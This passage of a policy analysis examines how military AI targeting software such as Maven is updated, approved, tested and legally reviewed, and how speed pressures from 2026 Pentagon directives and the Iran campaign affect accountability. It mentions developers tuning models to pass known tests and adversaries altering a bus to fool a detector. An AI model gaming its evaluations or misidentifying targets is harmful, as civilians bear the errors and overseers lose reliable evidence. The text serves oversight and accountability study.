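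Continuous delivery, the release of software in frequent small updates, extends this throughout the system's life. A developer changes the code, automated tests run, and users receive the change if it passes, sometimes the same day. If analysts report that the software keeps marking buses as launchers, the team can correct the fault within days. Under the old process, crews might have used the faulty software for years, so concern about civilian harm is a reason to want fast repairs.

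Suppose that on Monday the software marks a bus as a launcher, an officer approves a strike on it, and on Thursday an update happens to fix the fault. Investigators who test the software a month later will see it label the bus correctly, and may wrongly conclude that the officer ignored a good recommendation. To judge the officer fairly, they have to restore Monday's version and the data it was using.

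AI makes that harder because an engineer can read a change to ordinary code line by line, while retraining a model may alter how it behaves on many kinds of object without any single line that shows the change. Lugo and Davis (2026) ask in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* whether existing ways of buying can keep pace with systems that depend on changing data and models. The officer's experience of the software last month may also mislead him or her about how it behaves now. The next section covers how to test a system that keeps changing.

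### Standing approvals and engineers on site

Before software runs on a US military network, an official must grant it an authorization to operate, which means accepting the remaining cybersecurity risk on the military's behalf. When each large update needs a new approval that takes months, troops keep using a version with known security flaws while they wait for the fix. The commercial approach is a standing (or "continuous") authorization, in which the official examines how the team builds and monitors its software, and later updates go out without a new signature as long as the automated evidence stays satisfactory. Officials can also accept a colleague's approval of the same software instead of repeating the work.

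This probably improves security, since an approval signed last year offers little protection against an attack discovered last week. But an official no longer examines and signs off on each particular version. If an update causes harm, the official can say they approved a process, and the developers can say their update passed every check in it.

People may also read too much into the word "authorized". Security approval covers whether an intruder could get in or data could leak, not whether the software can recognize a school. If a logistics command approves a mapping tool for planning fuel deliveries and a strike cell then adopts it because of that approval, the chance of a break-in may be about the same, but an outdated building label now has far worse consequences.

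Suppliers also send engineers to work beside the people who use their products, a practice closely associated with Palantir, which calls them forward deployed engineers. The Pentagon's 2020 pathway likewise requires teams to develop software "in active collaboration with end users". An engineer sitting next to an analyst can notice in an afternoon that a crucial warning is hidden behind two menus, a problem that a requirements office in Washington might never discover.

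A contractor's engineer can change the system in an afternoon. If an analyst complains that the list of possible launchers is too long, the engineer might raise a threshold or hide the older reports. If nobody records the change, the officer who approves the next strike may not know that the list is different. Afterwards, the engineer can say that the military asked for the change, and the analyst can say that the engineer chose how to make it. The analyst answers to a commander, while the engineer answers to an employer that the military ordinarily directs through a contract.

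Having enough in-house expertise would help. McQuade and colleagues warned that without people on the government's own team who understand software, it is "impossible to effectively monitor and manage outsourced projects". They also wanted the Pentagon to demand the source code of software made specially for it, so that it could test and rebuild the software itself. People who cite the study only for its support of speed overlook this safeguard. However, the safeguard is limited because the Pentagon increasingly prefers to buy existing products, and their suppliers are much less willing to hand over the code.

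### Adoption figures and dots on a map

Commercial firms judge a product largely by how many people use it and how quickly it improves. These measures are useful to the military because some programmes have met every written requirement and still produced something soldiers avoided. The 2020 pathway requires users to assess at least once a year whether the software is worth the money, which gives them a say they rarely had before.

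Usage is a weak measure of targeting software, though, because it doesn't show how carefully analysts check the recommendations. An analyst who accepts 50 recommendations an hour uses the system heavily. A colleague who spends 20 minutes on each one, rejects half of them and calls another agency about a doubtful building is making better use of it, but will look like a reluctant adopter on a chart of clicks or cycle times. If funding depends on that chart, a manager has a reason to design the software so that accepting a recommendation is easier than questioning it, which can lead analysts to check less without anyone ordering them to.

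Manson calls Maven's shared map "Google Earth for war", with white dots that hold the details. Putting everything in one place is safer than copying coordinates between programs, where one mistyped digit can send a bomb to the wrong street. It also lets an officer see a friendly patrol near the target.

The traditional target folder was slow to read, but a careful reader could see the age of each photograph and notice that two reports disagreed. Targeting software shows the conclusion first, as a dot or a ranked line on a list. The folder may still be available to anyone who opens the item, but an officer with a queue of items will rely on what is visible without opening them. Whoever decides that the screen shows a label and a rank, and leaves the date of the last photograph one click away, influences how commanders weigh evidence. That person may be a designer at a software company who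 appears nowhere in the chain of approval. An investigator therefore needs to know what the approving officer's screen displayed at the time of approval, as well as what information was in the system. This may be impossible to establish if an update has since changed the layout and nobody kept a copy of the old one.

### The January 2026 strategy

By 2026 officials were being ordered to take the commercial approach, which had previously been only advice. On 9 January the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's name. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which in AI research means how well a system does what its makers and users intend. Poorly aligned targeting software could recommend the wrong targets.

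The strategy set deadlines that reflected this attitude. The Pentagon must be able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this ability becomes a "primary procurement criterion" for models. Military users also had to give a first demonstration of each of seven leading projects within six months. One of these projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for planning and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another is meant for "turning intel into weapons in hours not years".

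The 30-day target has a reasonable basis, since newer models usually make fewer mistakes and an enemy can buy the latest ones too. But it also ties military software updates to the release schedules of a few companies, which update their models mostly for reasons unrelated to war. Staff who have just learned where one model goes wrong may have to start again with its replacement.

Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes data-sharing rules, authorizations to operate, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. An office that refuses to share data with the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days. This may help targeting, where one agency's files could show that another agency's "depot" is a school. But an office might also withhold data because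 they are old and unreliable, and it would have to make that case within the same seven days.

Decisions about which AI tools to fund or drop will rest "principally" on measures of usage and "mission impact", and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The public text contains no measure of wrongly identified targets or harm to civilians. It demands "single accountable leaders" for the seven projects, but they report each month on progress, with a focus on speed of deployment, and can meet that requirement without ever having to explain an error.

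Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth put the point more bluntly in a speech the same month, saying that barriers in areas such as testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". In the autumn he applied the same idea to a class of weapons.

### The counter-drone memorandum

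On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a five-page memo to speed up the use of systems that detect and bring down drones. The Pentagon's inspector general had found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" left important bases exposed to drones, according to Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery*. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes Hegseth's promise that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection. The memo does not cover Maven, but it shows in unusual detail how treating delay as a risk affects the people who must approve a system.

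An official who rejects a request must now send a signed, written explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which is in charge of getting counter-drone systems into use. If the official has not answered after 30 days, the requester is expected to notify the defense secretary's office. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their review of a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The St Kitts Nevis Observer carries the Pentagon's press release with these terms, except for the signature requirement, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports.

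Some of these changes improve accountability. Previously, a request could sit in an office for months without anyone refusing it, but now every barrier needs a named owner and a deadline. A lawyer who refuses a request leaves a signed reason, which would be valuable evidence if a superior overruled the refusal and the system later hurt someone.

Officials must justify a refusal in writing, but neither the press release nor the news coverage mentions a signed explanation for approvals. An official with a doubtful file can approve it and move on, or refuse it and justify the refusal to a task force whose job is to field the equipment. Most people in that position would need strong doubts before refusing, and early warnings about new technology are seldom strong. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version of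 the memo dated 5 November requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections concern who handles legal reviews, and completed reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser.

Acting too soon also carries risks. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* recounts that in February 2026 US border officers near El Paso, Texas, fired a military laser at metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug-cartel drones. The officers had not coordinated with the aviation regulator, which briefly closed the surrounding airspace. The memo came months later and did not cause this mistake, but a slower approval might prevent others like it, and a "risk of inaction" entry does not cover them.

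The memo does keep several limits. The 10 days begin only when the lawyer has the necessary information, and the word "generally" allows exceptions in hard cases. Interim approvals require tests that indicate low or manageable risk. Commanders are supposed to weigh the danger of using a system against the danger of waiting, and the rules on when they may shoot have not changed. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), which began in April, is also examining how the services test, buy and use this equipment.

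### Does the software instruction offset the pressure?

The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect three weeks before Hegseth signed that memo. It covers nearly all Pentagon software in operational use, including counter-drone and targeting systems, and contains the strongest accountability language in the recent documents. Developers and their teams "remain fully accountable" for any code that AI writes or changes. They must treat such code as "unverified input", and a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to mean that personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly.

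The instruction also requires teams to keep a record of the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". One reason, according to Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for military software teams, is that code from an AI agent has a different origin from code a person wrote. Teams must also list the components of each product and keep a verifiable history of how they built it. They must set performance benchmarks for any AI function, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use.

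These records could solve some of the problems that continuous delivery creates for investigators. They could also make the counter-drone memo safer to apply. A service needs to know what has changed to decide sensibly whether a "material change" justifies a new safety review, and a good version history would show that.

These provisions leave gaps, however. Read literally, the record of models concerns the AI that helped to write or test the software. It would include a coding assistant that produced part of a map display but might omit the recognition model that labelled a truck on that map, although the list of components should capture at least some of the same information. No provision plainly requires a log of which version was running when an officer approved a particular target, which is the fact an investigator would most want. The term "fully accountable" has no stated penalty attached.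 It applies to a whole team as well as to individuals, and how far it binds a supplier's staff depends on the contract.

The instruction also does less to offset the pressure for speed than its accountability clauses suggest, because it too aims to make software development faster. Teams must treat testing and security checks as "continuous activities, not final gates". Officials who grant security approvals "will accept" standard evidence from shared software platforms to avoid repeating assessments. Independent government testers keep a role, but software teams have no general duty to stop and wait for them. Much of the record-keeping appears to rest on Pentagon policy rather than statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could probably waive it to speed up an AI project.

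The instruction only partly offsets the pressure, and mostly after the event. It gives investigators a better chance of finding out what the software was and who changed it, but it does not give a lawyer more than ten days or make a refusal less awkward for the official who signs it. A more direct remedy would be to require officials to sign approvals as well as refusals, and to record the version approved, its known faults and the reason for accepting them. That would take an official perhaps an hour, and investigators would again have a name and a version to start from after a bad strike.

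## Testing and legal review of software that keeps changing

An official who approves a new version of targeting software needs evidence of how often it is wrong and a legal opinion on whether forces may use it. A force can test and review an artillery shell design once, because shells of the same design are much alike. Targeting software may change every few weeks, so someone also has to decide which changes make the earlier evidence out of date.

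A sound acceptance procedure follows a set order. Staff write down what the tool is for and test it on data like those from the area where forces will use it. They count its false positives and false negatives, then test it again with its users operating it. A lawyer then reviews the tool. Finally, staff record its limits and list the changes that will require another test.

### Intended use and test data

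Suppose a hypothetical detector marks possible military buildings in satellite images of one coastal province. A testable description of its use names the province, the satellite, the kinds of building, the people who will see the marks and what they may do with them. "Finds military buildings" is too loose to test. The description might let analysts treat a mark as a reason to look more closely, but never as the only evidence for a target. Good test results then apply only to that use, so a strike cell that starts ranking the night's targets by the detector's scores is using it in an untested way.

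The test images have to resemble the province, including its haze, its building styles and the damage that bombing will cause. The main US rules on this are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued by the Pentagon's operational test office. Testers must keep an independent data set that they never share with the developers, because developers who know what is in the test can tune a model to pass it. The set must have no examples in common with the training data. It must also reflect real operations, allow for faulty inputs and include situations that are new to the model.

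In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting tool was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90%, according to Military Times. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data and called the tool "confidently wrong". An officer who used the confidence score to decide which results to check would have checked very few.

Even a representative test can miss serious failures. Testers can measure an aircraft at a few speeds and assume that it behaves similarly at the speeds in between, because they know from physics where that assumption fails, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense (2025) explains in a guidebook on testing AI that no comparable theory exists for most models trained on data. A tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, so a detector might correctly ignore a school at noon and at four o'clock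 but flag it at two, when the shadows fall differently. The department therefore recommends measuring worst-case performance separately, using testers who search for inputs that make the model fail.

Enemies can also look for weaknesses in the software. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport vehicle.

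### Counting both kinds of error

A detector can miss a military building or wrongly flag a civilian one. Suppose the province has 10,000 buildings, of which 200 are military (these numbers are invented). The detector correctly flags 180 of the military buildings (90%) and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800 (5%). An update then raises the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 8% and changes nothing else.

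| | Original version | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Military buildings found | 180 | 180 |
| Military buildings missed | 20 | 20 |
| Other buildings wrongly flagged | 490 | 784 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 19% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.9% | 92.0% |

Overall accuracy, the share of all 10,000 buildings that the detector labels correctly, falls by only three percentage points even though wrong nominations rise by 60%. It changes so little because civilian buildings vastly outnumber military ones. A detector that never flagged anything would score 98%, higher than either version.

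Testers therefore need two other measures. Recall is the share of military buildings that the detector finds, which is 90% both before and after the update. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, which falls from 27% to 19%. After the update, about four out of five flagged buildings are not military, and staff have to catch all of these errors.

Precision also depends on where the detector is used. If only 100 of the 10,000 buildings in the next province are military, the original detector makes 90 correct nominations and 495 wrong ones. Its precision drops to 15% even though the software has not changed.

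A small test can also hide a dangerous weakness. If the test images include 20 schools and the detector flags none, its true error rate on schools could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers would need about 300 schools without a mistake to lower that limit to 1%. The buildings that matter most to civilians are often rare in the data, so testers have to collect extra examples.

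### Maven's published accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the figures more narrowly, as about 60% for a tank in good weather and 30% in snow. Neither account separates missed objects from misidentified ones, so a low score could mean that Maven overlooked tanks, which mostly hurts the attacker, or that it labelled tractors as tanks, which endangers civilians.

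The figures are also old. They describe Maven's recognition models, which feed the Maven Smart System but are separate from it, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) explains. CSIS says the Smart System's performance has "improved dramatically" since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but that assessment concerned how few people a targeting team needed. CSIS gives no newer accuracy figure, and none appears to be public as of early December 2026. The models have very probably improved, but outsiders can't tell by how much, or whether they still perform poorly in snow.

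### Testing the tool together with its users

Testing the detector alone does not show how many wrongly identified buildings will reach a commander. The 2024 manual therefore requires testers to evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including the people who use it, and to examine the consequences of its errors. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) also warns that technical measures may not reflect performance in operations.

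In a useful trial, analysts would work through the detector's list at the pace the command expects in war, with known errors planted among the entries. A second group would do the same job without the detector. If the first group catches 95% of the 490 wrong nominations, about 25 get through. After the update, the same catch rate lets through 39. If the longer list also tires the analysts, so that they catch only 90%, the number rises to 78. The detector's own error rate went up by three percentage points, but the number of civilian buildings that pass the check has tripled. (Why people accept bad recommendations is a matter for a later section.)

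### Whether decision-support software needs a weapons review

A weapons review is a state's check, before it uses a new weapon, that it can do so lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires one whenever a party to the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The reviewer must determine whether using the weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances, and can reject it, approve it or approve it with conditions. A state that buys a system must do its own review and can't rely on the seller's assurances or another government's approval.

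More than 170 states have a duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to review new weapons, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 are known to do so. Most of the states that conduct reviews keep the results secret. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, reviews "weapons or weapon systems" as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law.

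Buchan argues that software used to choose targets needs a review even if a person makes the final decision. He defines "means" of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. That definition excludes navigation software but includes Gospel and Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to suggest buildings and people, respectively, as targets. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC also thinks systems that influence how forces use weapons need review. An article on the ICRC's blog (2022) goes further and calls for reviews of "technologies of warfare", whether or not they are weapons.

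However, the Protocol defines none of its key terms, and Blanchard and Bruun note that states have not yet addressed the question systematically. A recommendation injures nobody until a person acts on it. If everything that informs an attack counts as a means of warfare, the duty to review might extend to translation tools and weather forecasts, leaving the few lawyers who conduct reviews less time to examine missiles. A 1979 US Army regulation quoted by Buchan counts only components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect" as part of a weapon system, which would exclude a target list on a screen.

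Buchan has the stronger argument about tools that nominate targets, because his definition already excludes most of the software his opponents worry about. But winning the argument would achieve less than supporters may hope, because a reviewer examines a system's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. A tool meant for analysts who spend an hour on each building could easily pass review, and a force could then use it while spending only three minutes on each. The reviewer would need to state the pace of use they assumed.

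States can also review such software without settling what Article 36 covers. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests borrowing from cyber operations, where experts have proposed "software reviews" and "operational legal reviews" to get round similar doubts about definitions.

Lawyers who review this software depend on test results. Engineers often can't explain why a model reaches its conclusions, and Buchan warns that a good record without an explanation may be "more luck than judgement". He recommends that reviewers attach conditions to their approval. In his example, a driverless vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed on firm ground in good weather, and much worse otherwise. The reviewer approves it and gives commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works well.

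For the invented detector, the conditions might exclude hazy images and any province outside the test. Developers can record such limits on a "model card", a short document describing a model's intended uses and known weaknesses. The Department of Defense recommends model cards, along with a similar card for the training data. The most important limits should also appear beside the recommendation on the approving officer's screen.

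### Which changes require a new review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, and lawyers disagree over when an update makes an old system new. Buchan thinks this requires a material change, such as altering a defensive cyber tool so that it pursues an enemy into the enemy's own networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons to cover their whole life, including their time in service.

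Australia's approach suits software that learns while in use or changes through dozens of small updates, none of them material alone. Buchan's is closer to the treaty's wording and spares lawyers from reviewing trivial changes, which could soon become a formality. Under either approach, an old review is weak evidence about a new version. The lawyer approved the invented detector based on a 5% rate of wrong flags. The updated version flags 294 more civilian buildings, but a reviewer looking for a change of function would find none, because it does the same job in the same way.

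A force can avoid much of this argument by deciding before the first release what will trigger a new legal review. For instance, it could require one if the rate of wrong flags rises by more than one percentage point, or if the detector flags any school in the test set.

A new model needs the full procedure, because none of the old results carry over. If a model is trained on new data, testers have to repeat the tests, including the search for worst cases, because a model that gets better at recognizing barracks may get worse at recognizing clinics. If an engineer lowers the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a building, the same model will find more military buildings but also flag more civilian ones, so testers have to count missed military buildings and wrongly flagged civilian ones again. The existing test results and the lawyer's conditions do not cover a new use, even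 if the software has not changed.

Once testers have a good independent data set, they can repeat many of these tests on each new version in hours, which is fast enough for continuous delivery. They have to keep adding fresh examples, because developers who receive a score after every release will gradually learn what raises it, even if they never see the images.

### Testing language models

The 2024 manual does not apply to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but says it will be updated when test procedures mature. In 2025, the Department of Defense's guidebook described testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy". But by 2026, US forces were using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to identify and prioritize targets in Iran. *Testing the Limits*, published that August, calls for independent evaluation of these systems. It was written by Sarah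 Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law.

Precision and recall are hard to apply to a language model. A detector either flags a school or doesn't, but a language model might accurately summarize five reports on a building and omit that the newest is eight years old. An officer could approve an unlawful strike because of that omission, even though every sentence in the summary is true.

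Shoker and Dorsey argue that AI companies' own tests miss this kind of failure. Companies mostly compare models on fixed tasks in calm conditions, and the tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover military decision support or the law of war. Shoker and Dorsey want evaluators to test the model, its data, its users, the command structure and the pace of work together, and independent bodies to have the power to audit the results. Under their proposal, states would have to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law.

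They also criticize the Pentagon's claim to Congress that an AI assistant had cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. That figure measures only speed. Evaluating the assistant would require counting how many schools and clinics it got wrong and comparing that with how many staff got wrong without it.

No army has proved that its human staff can reliably apply the law at speed, so a commander could fairly ask why software must prove this in advance. It would be fairer and more practical to compare experienced officers who use the model with those who don't. Evaluators could give both groups the same target files with planted faults, such as an old photograph or two reports that disagree, and see whether the officers using the model catch more of them. If they do, that would be a good reason to use the model, but it would not prove that an attack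 based on its output was lawful.

An evaluation of this kind also goes out of date when the model changes. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude provided the Maven Smart System's language functions until at least spring 2026. After a contract dispute, however, the Pentagon required its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products. Palantir says its software can work with many models. That makes a replacement easier to install, but the new model may rank or summarize the same files differently, so evaluators would have to start again. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models leaves them little time.

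### Cuts to the test office, and the cost of waiting

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in use. The armed services run most tests themselves, and the office checks whether those are adequate and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. He said some of its functions were redundant and affected the Pentagon's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

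GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines the effects of staff cuts and reorganization at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 within a year, for several reasons. Remaining staff said they had to cover subjects in which they lacked expertise, and they saw a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. The reorganization also streamlined some processes. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorized civilian positions. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

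That may be true of a truck or a rifle, which the services have decades of experience in testing, but it is less reassuring for targeting software, where the methods are new and a second opinion is most useful. The office also wrote the 2024 manual, so its staff, now much smaller, would be the natural choice to write the missing rules for generative AI. It gives fast-track programmes little attention, with only about 15 of 110 on its list in February 2026. Outsiders also have less information, because the office's public annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July, according to a letter from members of Congress that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published.

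Senator Ruben Gallego raised the related danger of shorter tests in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, a week after the White House ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would offset any revision that "compresses" testing, how the new directive would prevent friendly fire resulting from decision-support systems' recommendations, and which civilian-harm staff would work on the risks of such systems. These were good questions because the directive's senior review mostly exempts that software, though keeping the old text would not have answered them.

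The objection to all these demands for testing is that delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose that the invented command already uses the detector with the 8% rate of wrong flags, and that a 5% version is waiting for approval. For every 10,000 buildings that staff examine in the meantime, the old version produces 294 more wrong nominations than the new one would. Soldiers may also die while a tool that could have found an enemy launcher is still in a laboratory. These harms are real, but nobody holds an inquiry into them.

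But the argument depends on the new version being better, and nobody knows that until someone has tested it. The waiting version could just as well be the one with the 8% rate. To find out quickly, a command can run the new version alongside the old one for a week or two, without acting on its output, and compare their mistakes. It can then release the new version for a limited use, such as suggesting where analysts should look, before anyone ranks targets with it. Testers can also save months by joining a project at the start. GAO found this practice largely missing from the Pentagon's main acquisition policies in an earlier audit, cited in the letter to Hegseth from the members of Congress. CNAS suggests relaxing some safety rules for test ranges when the system has no crew on board. None of these measures requires a force to use software on real targets before it knows how often the software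 is wrong.

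## Setting the pace: targets, staff and minutes per target

Even well-tested software wrongly suggests some buildings as targets, and how many of these errors staff catch depends partly on how long they have to check each one. That time depends on how many targets a force plans to attack, the deadline, and the number of reviewers. Commanders and politicians make those decisions, usually before anyone approves a particular strike, and can be held accountable for them as for any other order. An investigator who looks only at the officer who approved a mistaken strike will miss those decisions.

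### Where the pressure comes from

At 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February 2026, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, received President Trump's final order to attack Iran: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." The attack began less than ten hours later. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave this account at a press briefing on 2 March, transcribed in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. A very large first strike makes military sense because it exploits surprise, and whatever survives may move or hide. But it requires staff to have all the targets ready by a fixed hour.

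Caine said the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning. But according to CNN's sources, cited in IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*, senior Pentagon leaders repeatedly pressed for targets before the war, and analysts had to update information on thousands of sites. The analysts began with mobile missiles and aircraft, which threatened American forces most, and never got to many of the fixed sites. Two sources in a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KEYT said commanders bypassed database warnings about old intelligence for "expediency". Caine's account and the sources' can both be true, since a target can stay in a plan for years without anyone checking it again.

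Rechecking targets takes a long time. After relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update several thousand outdated targets there, according to Katrina Manson's reporting for Bloomberg. In 2026, American forces had been moving into the Middle East for 30 days before the attack. The shortage of time for the fixed sites therefore came from Washington's timetable and years of neglected records, not from Iran.

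When a target is mobile, the enemy does set the deadline. Matthew Fecteau, a serving US officer, recalls in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that Iraqi crews in the 1991 Gulf War fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before US forces could strike them. A commander can still decide not to strike a launcher if the evidence is weak, though its next missile may kill someone. Commanders have less choice when a missile is already in flight. By Caine's account, American air defences intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles in roughly the first 57 hours of the war.

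The wish to be fast also has a theory behind it. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described combat as a repeated loop in which each side observes, orients itself (works out what its observations mean), decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished reacting to the last change, so the opponent's decisions are always slightly out of date. British planners have a similar aim for their Digital Targeting Web, a network meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons. They want to sense, decide and strike "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries", according to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI.

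Boyd's argument supports hasty checks less than it may seem to. He put great weight on orientation, the step in which a force interprets what it sees, and a force that misreads the situation only acts on its mistake sooner by hurrying. The loop also describes a contest with an opponent who reacts. This gives a force good reason to hurry against a missile unit on the move, but little reason to rush an attack on a barracks that will still be there next week, unless destroying it today would keep the enemy from reacting.

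Officials also worry about rivals' automation. Manson told Democracy Now! that concern about China's military technology was one reason for starting Project Maven. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are aiming to take people out of the firing decision, for instance with a weapon that fires automatically when it detects movement. If he is right, a force that needs an officer to approve every shot could lose drone fights. That wouldn't mean its staff have less time to determine whether a building is a depot.

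### What the published figures count

Caine said US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. He counted Israel's strikes separately. The US figure comes from the military itself and is a count of attacks, not of decisions made that day. Caine did not say how many people had checked the targets or how many targets matched the descriptions in their files.

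The pace then dropped. Israel National News reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, put the total at nearly 2,000 targets after just under 100 hours, close to the figure from the Pentagon's AI chief. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 11,000 by 28 March. That is between 300 and 400 targets a day after the first day, about a third of the opening rate. The official counts are also imprecise. Cooper spoke of more than 2,000 munitions, but Caine had claimed tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance some two days earlier.

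Palantir's comparison with the 2003 Iraq war comes from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the company, which sells the software. In remarks replayed by Democracy Now!, he said that planning about 1,000 targets in 2003 had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that in 2026 one person did the same for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, the work on each target fell from more than a week of one person's time to about five minutes, even if that person worked 12 hours every day. Nobody could examine a building's history, its neighbours and the legal case for attacking it in five minutes, so Sankar was presumably describing the assembly of a plan from existing material. Even that is hard to reconcile with the years of planning Caine described, unless most of the work had been done before the two weeks began.

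Another popular comparison comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, reports that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a 2003 cell for urgent targets in Iraq that "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The corps did this in exercises, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The study drew largely on interviews with the corps, the Pentagon and contractors, and it examined how the military built the system, not how accurately the system chose targets. The two staff numbers may not be comparable, since one is the size of a cell and the other seems to include everyone who supported one. The live-fire exercises also took place where no civilians lived.

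Army leaders hope units will go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, repeated this goal in MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. The goal includes decisions to dismiss a target, so it doesn't mean 1,000 attacks. But if the same 20 people made all those decisions, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

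The highest figure in circulation, 5,000 targets a day, also comes from NGA officials. According to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a Ukrainian report based on an extract from Manson's book, computer vision raised US forces' pace from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and language models then raised it to 5,000. That final figure is 13 times the average daily rate in the first month of the Iran campaign, so it is best read as the system's processing capacity.

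Britain's Asgard programme is an army network for finding targets, deciding what to do about them and striking them. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop decision software for it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Digi24's *„Un moment «tanc versus cal» al secolului nostru”* ("A 'tank versus horse' moment of our century") reports remarks made in June by General Roly Walker, the head of the British Army. He said a planning cycle for a corps, a force of tens of thousands of soldiers, had gone from 72 hours to one. He expected a corps to hit up to ten times as many targets a day, limited only by its ammunition, and said he didn't know what its staff would do with the other 71 hours. ARX Robotics, a supplier, says its ground robot made Asgard's process ten times faster during a trial in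 Kenya, as reported in West's *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network* (2026).

All these numbers come from the forces that use the software, the agencies that run it or the companies that sell it. Some of the gains are probably real, but the numbers measure output and staff time. They don't show a commander that 20 people can safely do the work of 2,000, and nobody has reported a test of that.

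### Minutes per target

A commander needs only the number of targets, the number of reviewers and their working hours to estimate the time available to check each target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 reviewers work 12 hours a day for the three days before an attack, a total of 43,200 minutes. If the plan contains 1,000 targets, that is about 43 minutes of reviewer time per target.

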